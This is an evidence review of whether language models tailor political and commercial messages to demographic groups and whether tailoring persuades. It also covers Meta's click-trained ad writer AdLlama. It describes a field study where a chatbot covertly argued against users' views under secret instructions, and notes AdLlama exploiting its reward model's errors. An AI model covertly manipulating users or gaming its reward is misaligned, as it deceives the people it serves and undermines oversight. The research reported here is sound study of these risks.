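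Recognition is also much easier in a sample of unusually one-sided ads. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used the ordinary mix of ads that 891 Australians saw on Facebook. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed a person's gender from all the ads in one browsing session, about seven on average, and was right for 59% of nearly 64,000 sessions. In a smaller test with 100 sessions, GPT-5 reached 76% and human volunteers averaged 74%. Guessing a viewer's gender isn't quite the same task as guessing an ad's audience, and the models differ. But removing 99% of the ads probably raised o1-preview's accuracy a lot, since it reached 90.6% from a single ad each time.

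The six volunteers, who included people from law, computer science and human resources, did about as well as the best models. Recognising whom an ad is for may therefore take little more than general knowledge of the culture.

### Campaign practice or shared stereotypes

The themes that o1-preview found in real ads overlap with those in generated text. It associated children and caregiving with ads aimed at women, and technology with ads aimed at men. In Pauli and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.3 used "child" more often in political arguments aimed at women and "innovation" more often in those aimed at men.

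*Who Gets Which Message?* is less useful for comparing themes because its longer prompts told the model which themes to use. Those messages therefore can't show whether a model would appeal to young people with activism if it chose the theme itself.

The overlap may exist because models learned from advertisements and marketing guides in their training text how professionals match arguments to audiences. Alternatively, campaigns and models may draw on the same stereotypes. Both explanations predict overlap, so finding more of it wouldn't help distinguish them.

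Broader data on real ads only partly fit the stereotypes. In *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds*, Sudhoff, Perumal and colleagues (2026) collected 113,493 climate ads that ran on Meta between July 2024 and September 2025. They counted words from eight lists, each representing a way of framing the issue, and weighted the counts for each demographic group by how much that group saw each ad. Ads that reached men had more economic language and more language about solutions. Ads that reached women had more moral language, but also more about institutions, which isn't part of the caring-mother stereotype. Language about solutions was less common in ads that reached older people, and populist scepticism was more common.

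If a model wrote about institutions more often for women, that would be better evidence that it had learned from campaigns than another mention of children would be. But Sudhoff and colleagues' results also describe audiences, not advertisers' choices. A Mistral model wrote most of the word lists, so its associations may have influenced the measurement. The researchers also removed ads that closely resembled an earlier one, leaving 17,026. Removing them makes sense for a survey of topics, but it probably discarded many of the cases in which a campaign changed a few words for a different audience.

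Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, are more careful with the same kind of data. They describe the audiences of 8,047 ads from the 2024 US election as "exposure" and draw no conclusions about whom the advertisers meant to reach. In Florida, older audiences saw a disproportionate share of the ads about abortion, and younger audiences saw more about affordable housing. A model that relied on clichés about older people would be unlikely to choose abortion as their issue. But the pattern could come from the advertisers' plans, Meta's delivery or errors in the small language model's labels.

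### A direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared how models and real campaigns vary their text for the same demographic groups. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) comes closest, but its audiences were personality types rather than demographic groups. When people chose between ads side by side, ads written by a model received 51.14% of the clicks, compared with 48.86% for ads written by people. The model's ad for neurotic people beat the human one by 24.93% to 17.04%, while the human ad for open-minded people beat the model's by 31.82% to 26.21%.

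These figures show that the two kinds of ads were about equally popular, but not whether they were alike in other ways. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers many other tests of generated political messages. These tests also mostly measure whether the messages persuade, rather than whether a model adapts them to groups as a campaign would.

A suitable study could start with Meta's Ad Targeting Dataset. The researchers would use advertisers' settings to find campaigns that ran separate ads for women and men at the same time and for the same cause. They would keep near-duplicates, as well as campaigns that sent both groups the same text, because deciding not to tailor the text is part of a strategy.

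For each campaign, someone who hasn't seen the targeting would write a brief with the goal, the length and the available facts. Several models would then use this brief to write perhaps 50 messages for women and 50 for men, choosing the arguments themselves. The researchers would remove words that reveal the audience, such as "ladies", and people who don't know where a message came from or whom it was for would then record its main argument.

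An invented result for one clean-energy campaign shows how to compare the two. The first four columns of figures give the share of messages with each main argument, and the last two give the share for women minus the share for men, in percentage points:

| Main argument | Campaign, women | Campaign, men | Model, women | Model, men | Campaign difference | Model difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
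| Children's future | 30% | 20% | 60% | 10% | +10 | +50 |
| Heating bills | 45% | 25% | 10% | 30% | +20 | −20 |
| Jobs | 10% | 40% | 5% | 50% | −30 | −45 |
| Health | 15% | 15% | 25% | 10% | 0 | +15 |

Let c be the campaign's difference for an argument and m the model's. A simple measure of distance is the average size of m − c:

distance = (40 + 40 + 15 + 15) ÷ 4 = 27.5 points

A model that wrote the same messages for everyone would have a difference of zero in every row, so its distance from the campaign would be (10 + 20 + 30 + 0) ÷ 4 = 15 points. The model that tailors its messages is therefore further from the campaign's practice than one that doesn't tailor them.

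The distance doesn't distinguish a model that exaggerates from one that tailors in the wrong direction. A second measure, cosine similarity, ignores the overall size of the differences and compares only their pattern. It is 1 if the patterns are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite:

similarity = Σmc ÷ (√Σm² × √Σc²) = 1,450 ÷ (71.8 × 37.4) = 0.54

Like the campaign, the model uses the topic of children more for women and jobs more for men, but it exaggerates both differences. It also reverses the campaign's gender difference on heating bills.

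To find out whether the model is repeating a stereotype, the researchers could give the same brief to people with no campaign experience and ask which argument they would use for each group. Suppose that their differences, in the order of the table, are +45, −10, −45 and +10. The model's differences would then be 5 points from theirs on average, compared with 27.5 from the campaign's, which would favour the stereotype explanation. If the model had instead used heating bills more for women, as the campaign did and the people without campaign experience did not, it would more likely have learned something from campaigns.

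Two further comparisons would help show whether 27.5 points is a large difference. The researchers could split the campaign's own ads randomly into halves and measure the distance between them, to see how much of the difference is due to chance. They could also compare the campaign with others working for the same cause. If two professional campaigns typically differ by 25 points, there may be no common practice for a model to match.

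Campaigns may have used language models to write recent ads, in which case the study would partly compare models with each other. People almost certainly wrote most ads from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but today's models may have been trained on those ads. Searching the generated messages for long phrases from the originals would detect direct copying, but it would miss arguments that a model learned from the ads and reworded.

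## Whether tailored text persuades its audience more

Several research teams have used randomised experiments to test whether tailored messages persuade people better than generic ones.

### When matching can help

The most that matching can add depends on how the groups respond to the messages available. Let w(g) be group g's share of the population, and let P(m, g) again stand for the average attitude change that message m causes in group g. Then

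maximum targeting gain = Σ w(g) × [the largest P(m, g) for that group] − the largest value, over all messages m, of Σ w(g) × P(m, g)

In the first part, each group gets the message that works best for it, and in the second, everyone gets the single message that works best on average. The gain from a particular writer's choices can be negative, but this maximum can't, because a targeted campaign can still send every group the same message.

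Suppose a campaign has one clean-energy appeal about heating bills and another about grandchildren, and that the two groups are of equal size. The figures are points of added support:

| | Young men | Older women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating bills | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Grandchildren | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The heating-bills appeal works best on both groups, so tailoring can gain nothing. This is true even though the grandchildren appeal works five times as well on older women as on young men. A campaign that looked only at this difference would send older women the grandchildren appeal, which works less well on them than the heating-bills appeal.

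Suppose the heating-bills appeal moves older women by 3 points instead of 6. Its average falls to 3.5, which is still the best for any single message. But older women now respond better to the grandchildren appeal, so matching yields 4 points among the men and 5 among the women. That averages 4.5, so matching gains at most one point. If older women made up only a tenth of the audience, the gain would be at most 0.2 points, because the other nine tenths would get the same message either way.

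A campaign also has to find the best message for each group, and errors in its data make targeting look more effective than it is. Suppose two ads each move everyone by 3 points, but a small survey measures the first ad's effect as 4 points among men and 2 among women, and the second's as 2 among men and 4 among women. Picking the ad with the higher figure for each group suggests an effect of 4 points, a gain of 1 point from targeting, although the real gain is zero. A fair test must therefore choose the messages using one survey and measure their effects in another.

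### Choosing ads by their measured effects

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, ran a test of this kind with video ads and no language model. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many ads about a policy or read only basic information about it. Some ads supported or opposed the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and others dealt with a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers trained a statistical model on the responses to predict which ad would work best on each person. In the second phase, they compared three strategies on over 5,000 participants: showing each person the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, or an ad chosen at random.

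According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, matching ads to a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using up to four attributes added no further benefit. The advantage also depended heavily on the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even random ads moved opinion on basic income, while only targeted ads clearly shifted opinion on the immigration bill.

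This result is good evidence that targeting can make messages more persuasive, and it is a useful benchmark for language models. But Tappin and colleagues measured thousands of responses to finished ads, while a model that receives only the words "woman, over 65" has to predict such responses without that data. The gain could also depend on which attribute is targeted, since people of different parties probably disagree more about immigration than people of different ages or genders do.

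Targeted ads show larger effects when they are compared with random ads, but this is an easier test. Harukawa (2021) found that choosing ads by predicted response, rather than at random, raised dislike of Joe Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered intention to vote for him by 7.1 points. Some of that effect may come from avoiding weak ads, which a campaign can do without targeting anyone.

### GPT-4 with and without the reader's profile

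Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailoring by a language model on 8,587 Americans in 2023. Most participants read one message of about 200 words on one of four issues, and a control group read nothing. For some readers, GPT-4 received between one and nine of their real attributes. For others it received attributes they didn't have (false targeting), or no attributes at all. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue. The table gives the increase in support over the control group, in percentage points:

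| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Falsely targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones (p = 0.226) and 1.71 points better than the falsely targeted ones (p = 0.152). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero, and neither difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The generic messages did significantly better than the falsely targeted ones (p = 0.016).

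A rough calculation from the p-values gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the advantage of tailored over generic messages. The experiment could therefore have missed a gain of half a point, but a gain of several points is very unlikely.

The results varied by issue. The generic messages were significantly more persuasive on China and NATO, while the tailored ones had a small, uncertain advantage on digital privacy. On renewable energy, the issue closest to the clean-energy appeal, none of the messages had a detectable effect. Support was already very high, which left little room for persuasion.

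Giving GPT-4 more information didn't clearly help. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points on average (p = 0.20), and no attribute, including age and gender, worked better than the others. Tailored messages did persuade people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people, but the researchers looked for such differences on six traits, so this one could be chance. The finding also doesn't show that tailored messages persuaded older people more than generic ones did, because it only compares older people with younger ones.

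When GPT-4 tailored a message, it could use the reader's attributes to choose arguments and tone, but it wasn't allowed to mention them or make the tailoring obvious. The generic messages had no such restriction, which may have given them a small advantage. The correct and false conditions shared the same instructions, so comparing those two is a cleaner test of whether matching a message to its reader matters.

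Second, although Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic condition "best message", GPT-4 wrote a new generic text for each reader, and nobody tested these texts to find the strongest. A campaign that tested its generic messages and sent the strongest to everyone would probably gain more than 6.20 points, so the benefit of targeting is likely to be even lower than in this comparison. Similarly, in studies that favour tailoring, a tailored message that beats an untested generic one may still lose to a generic message that a campaign has chosen carefully.

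### The dispute over demographics

Teeny and Matz, who had reported benefits from messages matched to personality, objected to this study in a letter to the journal. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) summarise the letter's two explanations for the result. One is that GPT-4 hadn't personalised the messages enough. The other is that the researchers had used "simple sociodemographics" where they needed "rich psychological characteristics".

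Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first explanation. Their data had shown that readers barely noticed the tailoring. They called the second puzzling, because party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and campaigns know these traits of voters but rarely know their personalities. They also pointed out that several studies Teeny and Matz cited hadn't directly measured attitude change.

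The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Hackenburg and Margetts had already written that better models or prompts might find an advantage, and neither side claims that tailoring never works. If Teeny and Matz are right, their objection is discouraging for demographic conditioning, because a prompt that names only an age band and a gender gives the model too little information to tailor a message well.

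The original study also offers other explanations. The strongest arguments on these issues may not have depended on who was reading, or GPT-4 may have represented each group's beliefs inaccurately.

### Different style, same argument

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the position each person had just expressed. For neutral people, it argued for more immigration in the first experiment, because of a programming error, and for a randomly assigned side in the second. It wrote some people a generic message and others a message tailored to their survey answers, including age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation and party. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation with the model.

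Nearly all the approaches worked, moving opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored messages had no clear advantage over the generic ones. The experiments could detect a difference of about 2 points but could have missed a smaller one. The result was similar for people who started with liberal, conservative or neutral views.

The researchers also found that GPT-4 had changed the presentation for each reader but kept much the same central argument. They converted each message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, then plotted the messages so that similar ones were close together. The tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters. But when the researchers had GPT-4o summarise each message's main argument in one sentence and plotted the summaries, the two kinds overlapped almost completely.

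This could explain why there was no gain, because rewording one argument may not produce messages that groups rank differently. Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, could choose among many separately made ads. However, one-sentence summaries leave out secondary arguments, so GPT-4 may have varied these more than the plots show.

Other models vary their arguments more, as Llama-3.3 did when it opposed a carbon tax in Pauli and colleagues' experiment. Such arguments might produce a larger gain, or a larger loss if the stereotypes behind them are wrong, but that experiment didn't measure persuasion.

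Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, gave GPT-4o information about people's values instead of their demographics. In a German-language study, they asked 271 people about four trade-offs, such as lower taxes versus a stronger welfare state. GPT-4o turned a person's answers into a political profile, then used it to write arguments against that person's views on nuclear power, party bans, government debt and motorway speed limits.

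Afterwards, agreement with the opposing view averaged 3.22 on a nine-point scale for generic messages, 3.05 for tailored ones and 2.95 for messages written for the opposite profile. The order is the same as in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. Behl and Zarbock describe the difference between 3.22 and 2.95 as significant (p = 0.025), but their p-values appear to be one-sided, which means they count chance differences in only one direction. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.05, which is borderline. The study is small, but it gives no sign that tailoring messages to a detailed political profile makes them more persuasive.

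### Donation appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* measured donations in two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. The personalised posts each addressed one of 24 audiences, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity.

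In the first experiment, correctly personalised posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, they each received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. The advantage over generic posts was statistically significant.

These averages combine posts by people and by GPT-4.5. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments, so better writing by the model can't explain why the gain appeared only in the second. The human writers changed from students and graduates with training in behavioural science to ordinary Americans, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. This may have made the human writers' personalised posts more effective, but the benefit of personalisation didn't differ significantly between human and model posts, so the cause remains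 unclear.

Participants also rated how persuasive each post was, from 1 to 7. These are the averages from the second experiment:

| Writer | Correctly personalised | Generic | Falsely personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| People | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

In both experiments, correct personalisation made no difference to the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, but false personalisation lowered them significantly. The human posts showed no such drop. GPT-4.5 may have tailored its posts more conspicuously, making it easier for readers to notice that a post was meant for somebody else.

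The false profiles were also extreme. An older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. A campaign with a slightly inaccurate database would usually make smaller mistakes.

### The cost of a wrong profile

The penalty for false targeting matters because campaigns have to guess some attributes. Suppose a correctly tailored message gains b points over a generic one, and a wrongly tailored one loses c points. If a share a of the profiles is correct, tailoring helps on average only when

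a × b > (1 − a) × c, which means a > c ÷ (b + c)

If tailoring gains 1 point when the profile is correct and loses 2 when it is wrong, two thirds of the profiles must be correct to break even. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, even correctly tailored messages did worse on average than the generic message, so on those figures no level of accuracy would be enough to break even.

A message based on a correct demographic label can also be wrong for the person who receives it. For example, a woman over 65 may receive an appeal about grandchildren when she has none. In these experiments, that message would count as correctly tailored, so the average effect of correct tailoring may already include many messages that didn't fit their readers.

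### What the favourable studies compared

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report that ChatGPT's personalised messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. Their experiments are often cited as evidence that model-tailored messages persuade better, but most of the tests compared messages tailored to different personalities with each other. In the first study, for example, people judged which of two iPhone ads was more effective, one written for extraverts and the other for introverts. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the extravert ad. This means that a matched ad beats a mismatched one, but it does not show whether either is better than an ordinary iPhone ad.

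Only the last study included generic ads. The researchers knew the personalities of 297 participants from earlier surveys and had ChatGPT write ads for each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one. They also rated the ad 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant.

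The generic ads were also a weak baseline. The researchers prompted only for a short ad for a weekend in Rome and showed each person one of five results at random. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that their other studies can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested whether people rate political ads higher when the ads suit their own level of openness to new experiences. It did not include generic ads for comparison. The researchers measured each reader's openness and used a program to estimate which level of openness each ad would appeal to. People gave higher ratings to real political ads from Facebook that were closer to their own level. When GPT-3 rewrote ads for people of high or low openness, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect was significant for ChatGPT's versions,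 but less than half as large as for the real ads.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. This figure comes from a simulation that counts people as persuaded when their rating of the ad passes the middle of a five-point scale, so it estimates how many more would call the ad persuasive, not how many would change their opinion or vote. In later experiments by the same group, personality-matched ads kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

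The most widely quoted result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people each debated a topic live for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. The researchers assigned each participant a side at random and gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

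When GPT-4 had information about the person it was debating, the odds that the person came to agree with it more were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who had no information about each other. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of personalisation.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a person without information |
|---|---|
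| Person with information | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without information | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with information | +81.2% (p < 0.01) |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so information about the participant raised the odds by about 49%. This difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) and is based on about 150 debates in each of the two conditions.

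Later papers have described Salvi and colleagues' result loosely. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* lists it among studies in which people "rated" demographically personalised content as more persuasive than generic content. Salvi and colleagues measured changes in agreement after a debate, which is stronger evidence than a rating, and their headline figure doesn't use a generic message as its baseline.

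This study is still the best evidence that simple demographic facts can make a model more persuasive. It is less clear how GPT-4 used them. The researchers compared its personalised and ordinary arguments on features such as analytical language, emotional tone and readability, and found almost no difference.

### A larger test of personalised conversations

A much larger set of conversation experiments found a smaller benefit from personalisation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 77,000 people and tested three ways to personalise the conversations. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, one method gave the model the person's initial attitude in the prompt, another trained the model further to personalise its replies, and the third used a separate reward model to predict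 which of several possible replies would persuade that person most.

Personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. An effect this small fits most of the other results. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could have missed it, and it is within Hackenburg and Margetts's confidence interval. It also suggests that the benefit in Salvi and colleagues' debates was either specific to that format or partly due to chance.

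No larger test of tailored messages from 2026 appears to have changed this conclusion. In November 2026, Velez and colleagues still described the effects of microtargeting as modest, citing Tappin and colleagues, Hackenburg and Margetts, and the openness experiments from 2023 and 2024. The newest model in the experiments on written messages is GPT-4.5, from early 2025. Today's models may write better tailored messages, but they may also write better generic ones, and the gain from tailoring depends on the difference between the two.

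### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the writer knew about the reader, how they measured persuasion, and whether they included a generic message:

| Study | Information about the reader | Outcome | Tailored compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Attitude after one message | 1.4 points lower, unclear |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Attitude change | No clear difference |
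| Behl and Zarbock | Political values | Agreement after one message | Slightly lower, unclear |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Donations | Higher in one of two experiments |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | Higher for a trip, unclear for sneakers |
| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | Openness | Ratings | Not tested |
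| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Agreement after a debate | Higher (p = 0.04) |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare tailored messages with, because mismatched messages are easier to beat than generic ones. On NATO, for example, Hackenburg and Margetts's correctly tailored messages beat the mismatched ones by 4.66 points but did 2.75 points worse than the generic ones. Without the generic messages for comparison, targeting would have looked successful.

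The results also depend on the outcome measured. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, found three studies that had directly measured how targeted messages from language models affected attitudes. None found a significant difference between targeted and untargeted messages. The review's evidence in favour of targeting came from people's judgements of how persuasive a message was.

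Such ratings are only a rough guide to persuasion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* defends their use by citing a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and measures of attitudes or intentions, but this means ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in those measures. In Matz and colleagues' research, too, matching usually had a stronger effect on ratings than on how much people said they would pay. The second donation experiment is an exception, since it found a gain in money but no clear gain in ratings.

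Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics, as Teeny and Matz argue, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The personality studies mostly used the easier baseline and the easier outcome, so tailoring to age or gender might have produced equally favourable results. The positive results in the debates and the donation experiment came from tailoring to demographics and politics, though Behl and Zarbock found no gain from tailoring to political values. To settle the question, a researcher would need to compare personality and demographic tailoring against the same generic messages, using the same outcome.

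Conversation could also help, because a model can adjust to what a person says. But Argyle and colleagues' conversations, in which GPT-4 was given the person's background, persuaded no better than a single generic message. Finally, some subjects allow more tailoring than others. An ad for Rome can feature museums for one person and nightclubs for another, while there are fewer ways to vary an ad for a pair of sneakers.

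None of these experiments separately tests a message tailored to a "woman over 65". Hackenburg and Margetts come closest, since some of their readers received messages tailored to a single attribute, such as age or gender. Those messages were no more persuasive than the others.

### Persuasion outside surveys

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to read a message and asked for their opinion straight afterwards. People who receive a campaign's messages may not read them as closely.

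Velez and colleagues measured how much this matters in a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot with the features of commercial ones, and participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

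The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, and covert persuasion moved it by an estimated 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

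One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Among people who did encounter it, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. The covert group was also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

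The experiment didn't test tailoring, because it didn't compare the same arguments with and without information about the reader. An ad also differs from a chatbot, since a campaign can pay to show it repeatedly. But the results are a reason not to apply the percentages from surveys directly to an election. If a tailored message has a half-point advantage among people who read all of it, and only one in ten does, the advantage across the whole audience is 0.05 points.

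Tailoring could also change how many people read the message, which an experiment that pays everyone to read can't measure. For example, a generic appeal might move its readers by 4 points and a tailored one by 4.5. If half the audience reads the generic appeal but only 40% reads the tailored one, perhaps because it looks like an ad for old people, the generic appeal has the larger average effect across the whole audience, 2 points compared with 1.8. If the mention of grandchildren instead gets more older women to stop scrolling, the tailored appeal could do better than any of the survey experiments suggest.

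## Systems that join a model to a platform or to user data

When a campaign asks a chatbot for an appeal and pastes it into Meta's ad software, writing and delivery are separate steps. Some systems now connect them. Others give a language model a memory of the user, or have it text voters on a campaign's list.

### AdLlama, a writer trained on clicks

Meta's ad software has a feature called Text Generation. The advertiser types an ad, and a language model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once.

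The first model behind the feature, released in November 2023, was a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters. Meta trained it to imitate ads that a larger model had rewritten to follow instructions such as "make clear" and "make actionable". Such training teaches a model what a good ad is supposed to look like, but it doesn't use data on whether anyone clicked on the ads.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, AdLlama, that did learn from clicks. The data came from an older feature that lets advertisers write several texts for the same ad. The image, title and targeting settings stay the same, so a difference in click rates should mostly come from the text. The researchers formed about 7 million pairs from texts with at least 2,000 views each and marked the text with the higher click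 rate in each pair as better.

They then trained a *reward model*, a program that gives each text a score, r. For an ad x and two possible texts, y₁ and y₂, it estimates

probability that y₁ does better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if y₁ scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded results as closely as possible.

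On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason is noise in the data. At a click rate of 3%, 2,000 views bring about 60 clicks, and chance can easily move that number up or down by eight, so some of the "better" texts probably got more clicks only by chance.

In the last step, the language model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise the average of

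r(x, y) − β × (how far the model has moved from its starting point) − α × (length of y)

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write longer and longer ads. Even with both penalties, too much training produced irrelevant or repetitive text that still scored well, because the model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers used a second reward model and some human ratings to decide which stage of training to keep.

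In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model, built from the same Llama model but without the click data. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03), at about 3.3% versus 3.1%. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a larger difference, 3.44% compared with 3.04%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

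Better writing may not explain the whole increase in click rate. Advertisers with AdLlama made about the same number of ads as those without it but ran more versions of them, an average of 19.9 versions in total compared with 16.8. Meta's delivery software favours the versions that do best, so having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the individual texts were no better. The test measured the effect of offering AdLlama to an advertiser, so it can't separate the effect of better writing from the effect of more versions.

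### What AdLlama can learn about groups

AdLlama's training data had one click rate for each text, covering everyone who saw it. An invented example shows what this leaves out. Two texts for the same ad each reach 8,000 women and 2,000 men, with these click rates:

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Text B | 3% | 4% | 3.2% |

The reward model would learn from this pair only that text A is better, although men clicked on text B four times as often. Showing text A to the women and text B to the men would bring 320 + 80 = 400 clicks, a rate of 4%.

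The model may still learn about groups indirectly, because the reward model scores a text in the context of a particular ad. Most people who see an ad for stairlifts are probably older. If stairlift ads get more clicks when they mention grandchildren, the reward model can learn this about stairlift ads, and the product acts as a proxy for age. An appeal for clean energy gives fewer clues about its readers.

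The click rates could also be misleading if Meta showed the two texts in a pair to different mixes of people, a problem known as *divergent delivery*. The targeting settings were the same, but the older feature automatically searched for the text that worked best, and one text may have reached more of the people who often click on ads. This is probably a smaller problem for text than for pictures, since Ali and colleagues found in 2019 that an ad's text had little effect on who saw it.

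AdLlama mostly learns what gets clicks overall. But the advertiser can select several of the text versions it writes, and Meta's delivery software can learn which people click on each one. In the example, AdLlama could write both texts without any information about gender, and the delivery software could start showing text B mainly to men. Together, the two systems would be tailoring ads by gender, even though no prompt or targeting setting mentioned it.

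An outsider would find this hard to detect. If the ad is political, Meta's archive shows the text and the makeup of the audience. But to work out what the model contributed, a researcher would also need the advertiser's original text, the suggestions it rejected, and each version's click rate by group. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, published results only for advertisers as a whole. Their list of industries has no politics category, but they suggest the same method could improve public campaigns about vaccination or energy use.

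### Automated ad creation in 2026

Meta sells much of its automation under the name Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the software decides who sees which version, where they see it and at what price. A campaign qualifies as Advantage+ only if it leaves the budget, audience and placements largely to the software. Excluding a single placement, such as Messenger, in the campaign's settings disqualifies it.

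Advertisers have also lost some of their manual controls. According to Rijo, Meta stopped letting them exclude people based on detailed targeting, such as interests, in January 2025. Some advertisers excluded Ted Nugent's fans this way in 2022, but they apparently can no longer do so.

Meta has meanwhile added tools that make the ads themselves. In June, it announced an "end-to-end" suite that needs only context and guidance from advertisers, according to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026). The new features included text generation and ways to test ads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). By October, advertisers could use Meta's Ads Creative Studio to turn one video into several with different captions, lengths or endings (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*).

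Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, eventually wants advertisers to provide only a credit card number and a business goal. The marketers interviewed in Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* think this is a long way off. They say Meta's current system rewards advertisers for uploading a wide range of ads and leaving the audience broad, so that the software can determine which ads appeal to which people.

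This can create a lot of work for people. One agency had a client who wanted 300 pieces of material on a single concept. After planning for four types of customer and five new concepts for each, the agency needed 1,000 pieces. The agency still divided the public into groups and wrote for them, even though the software would decide who saw the material.

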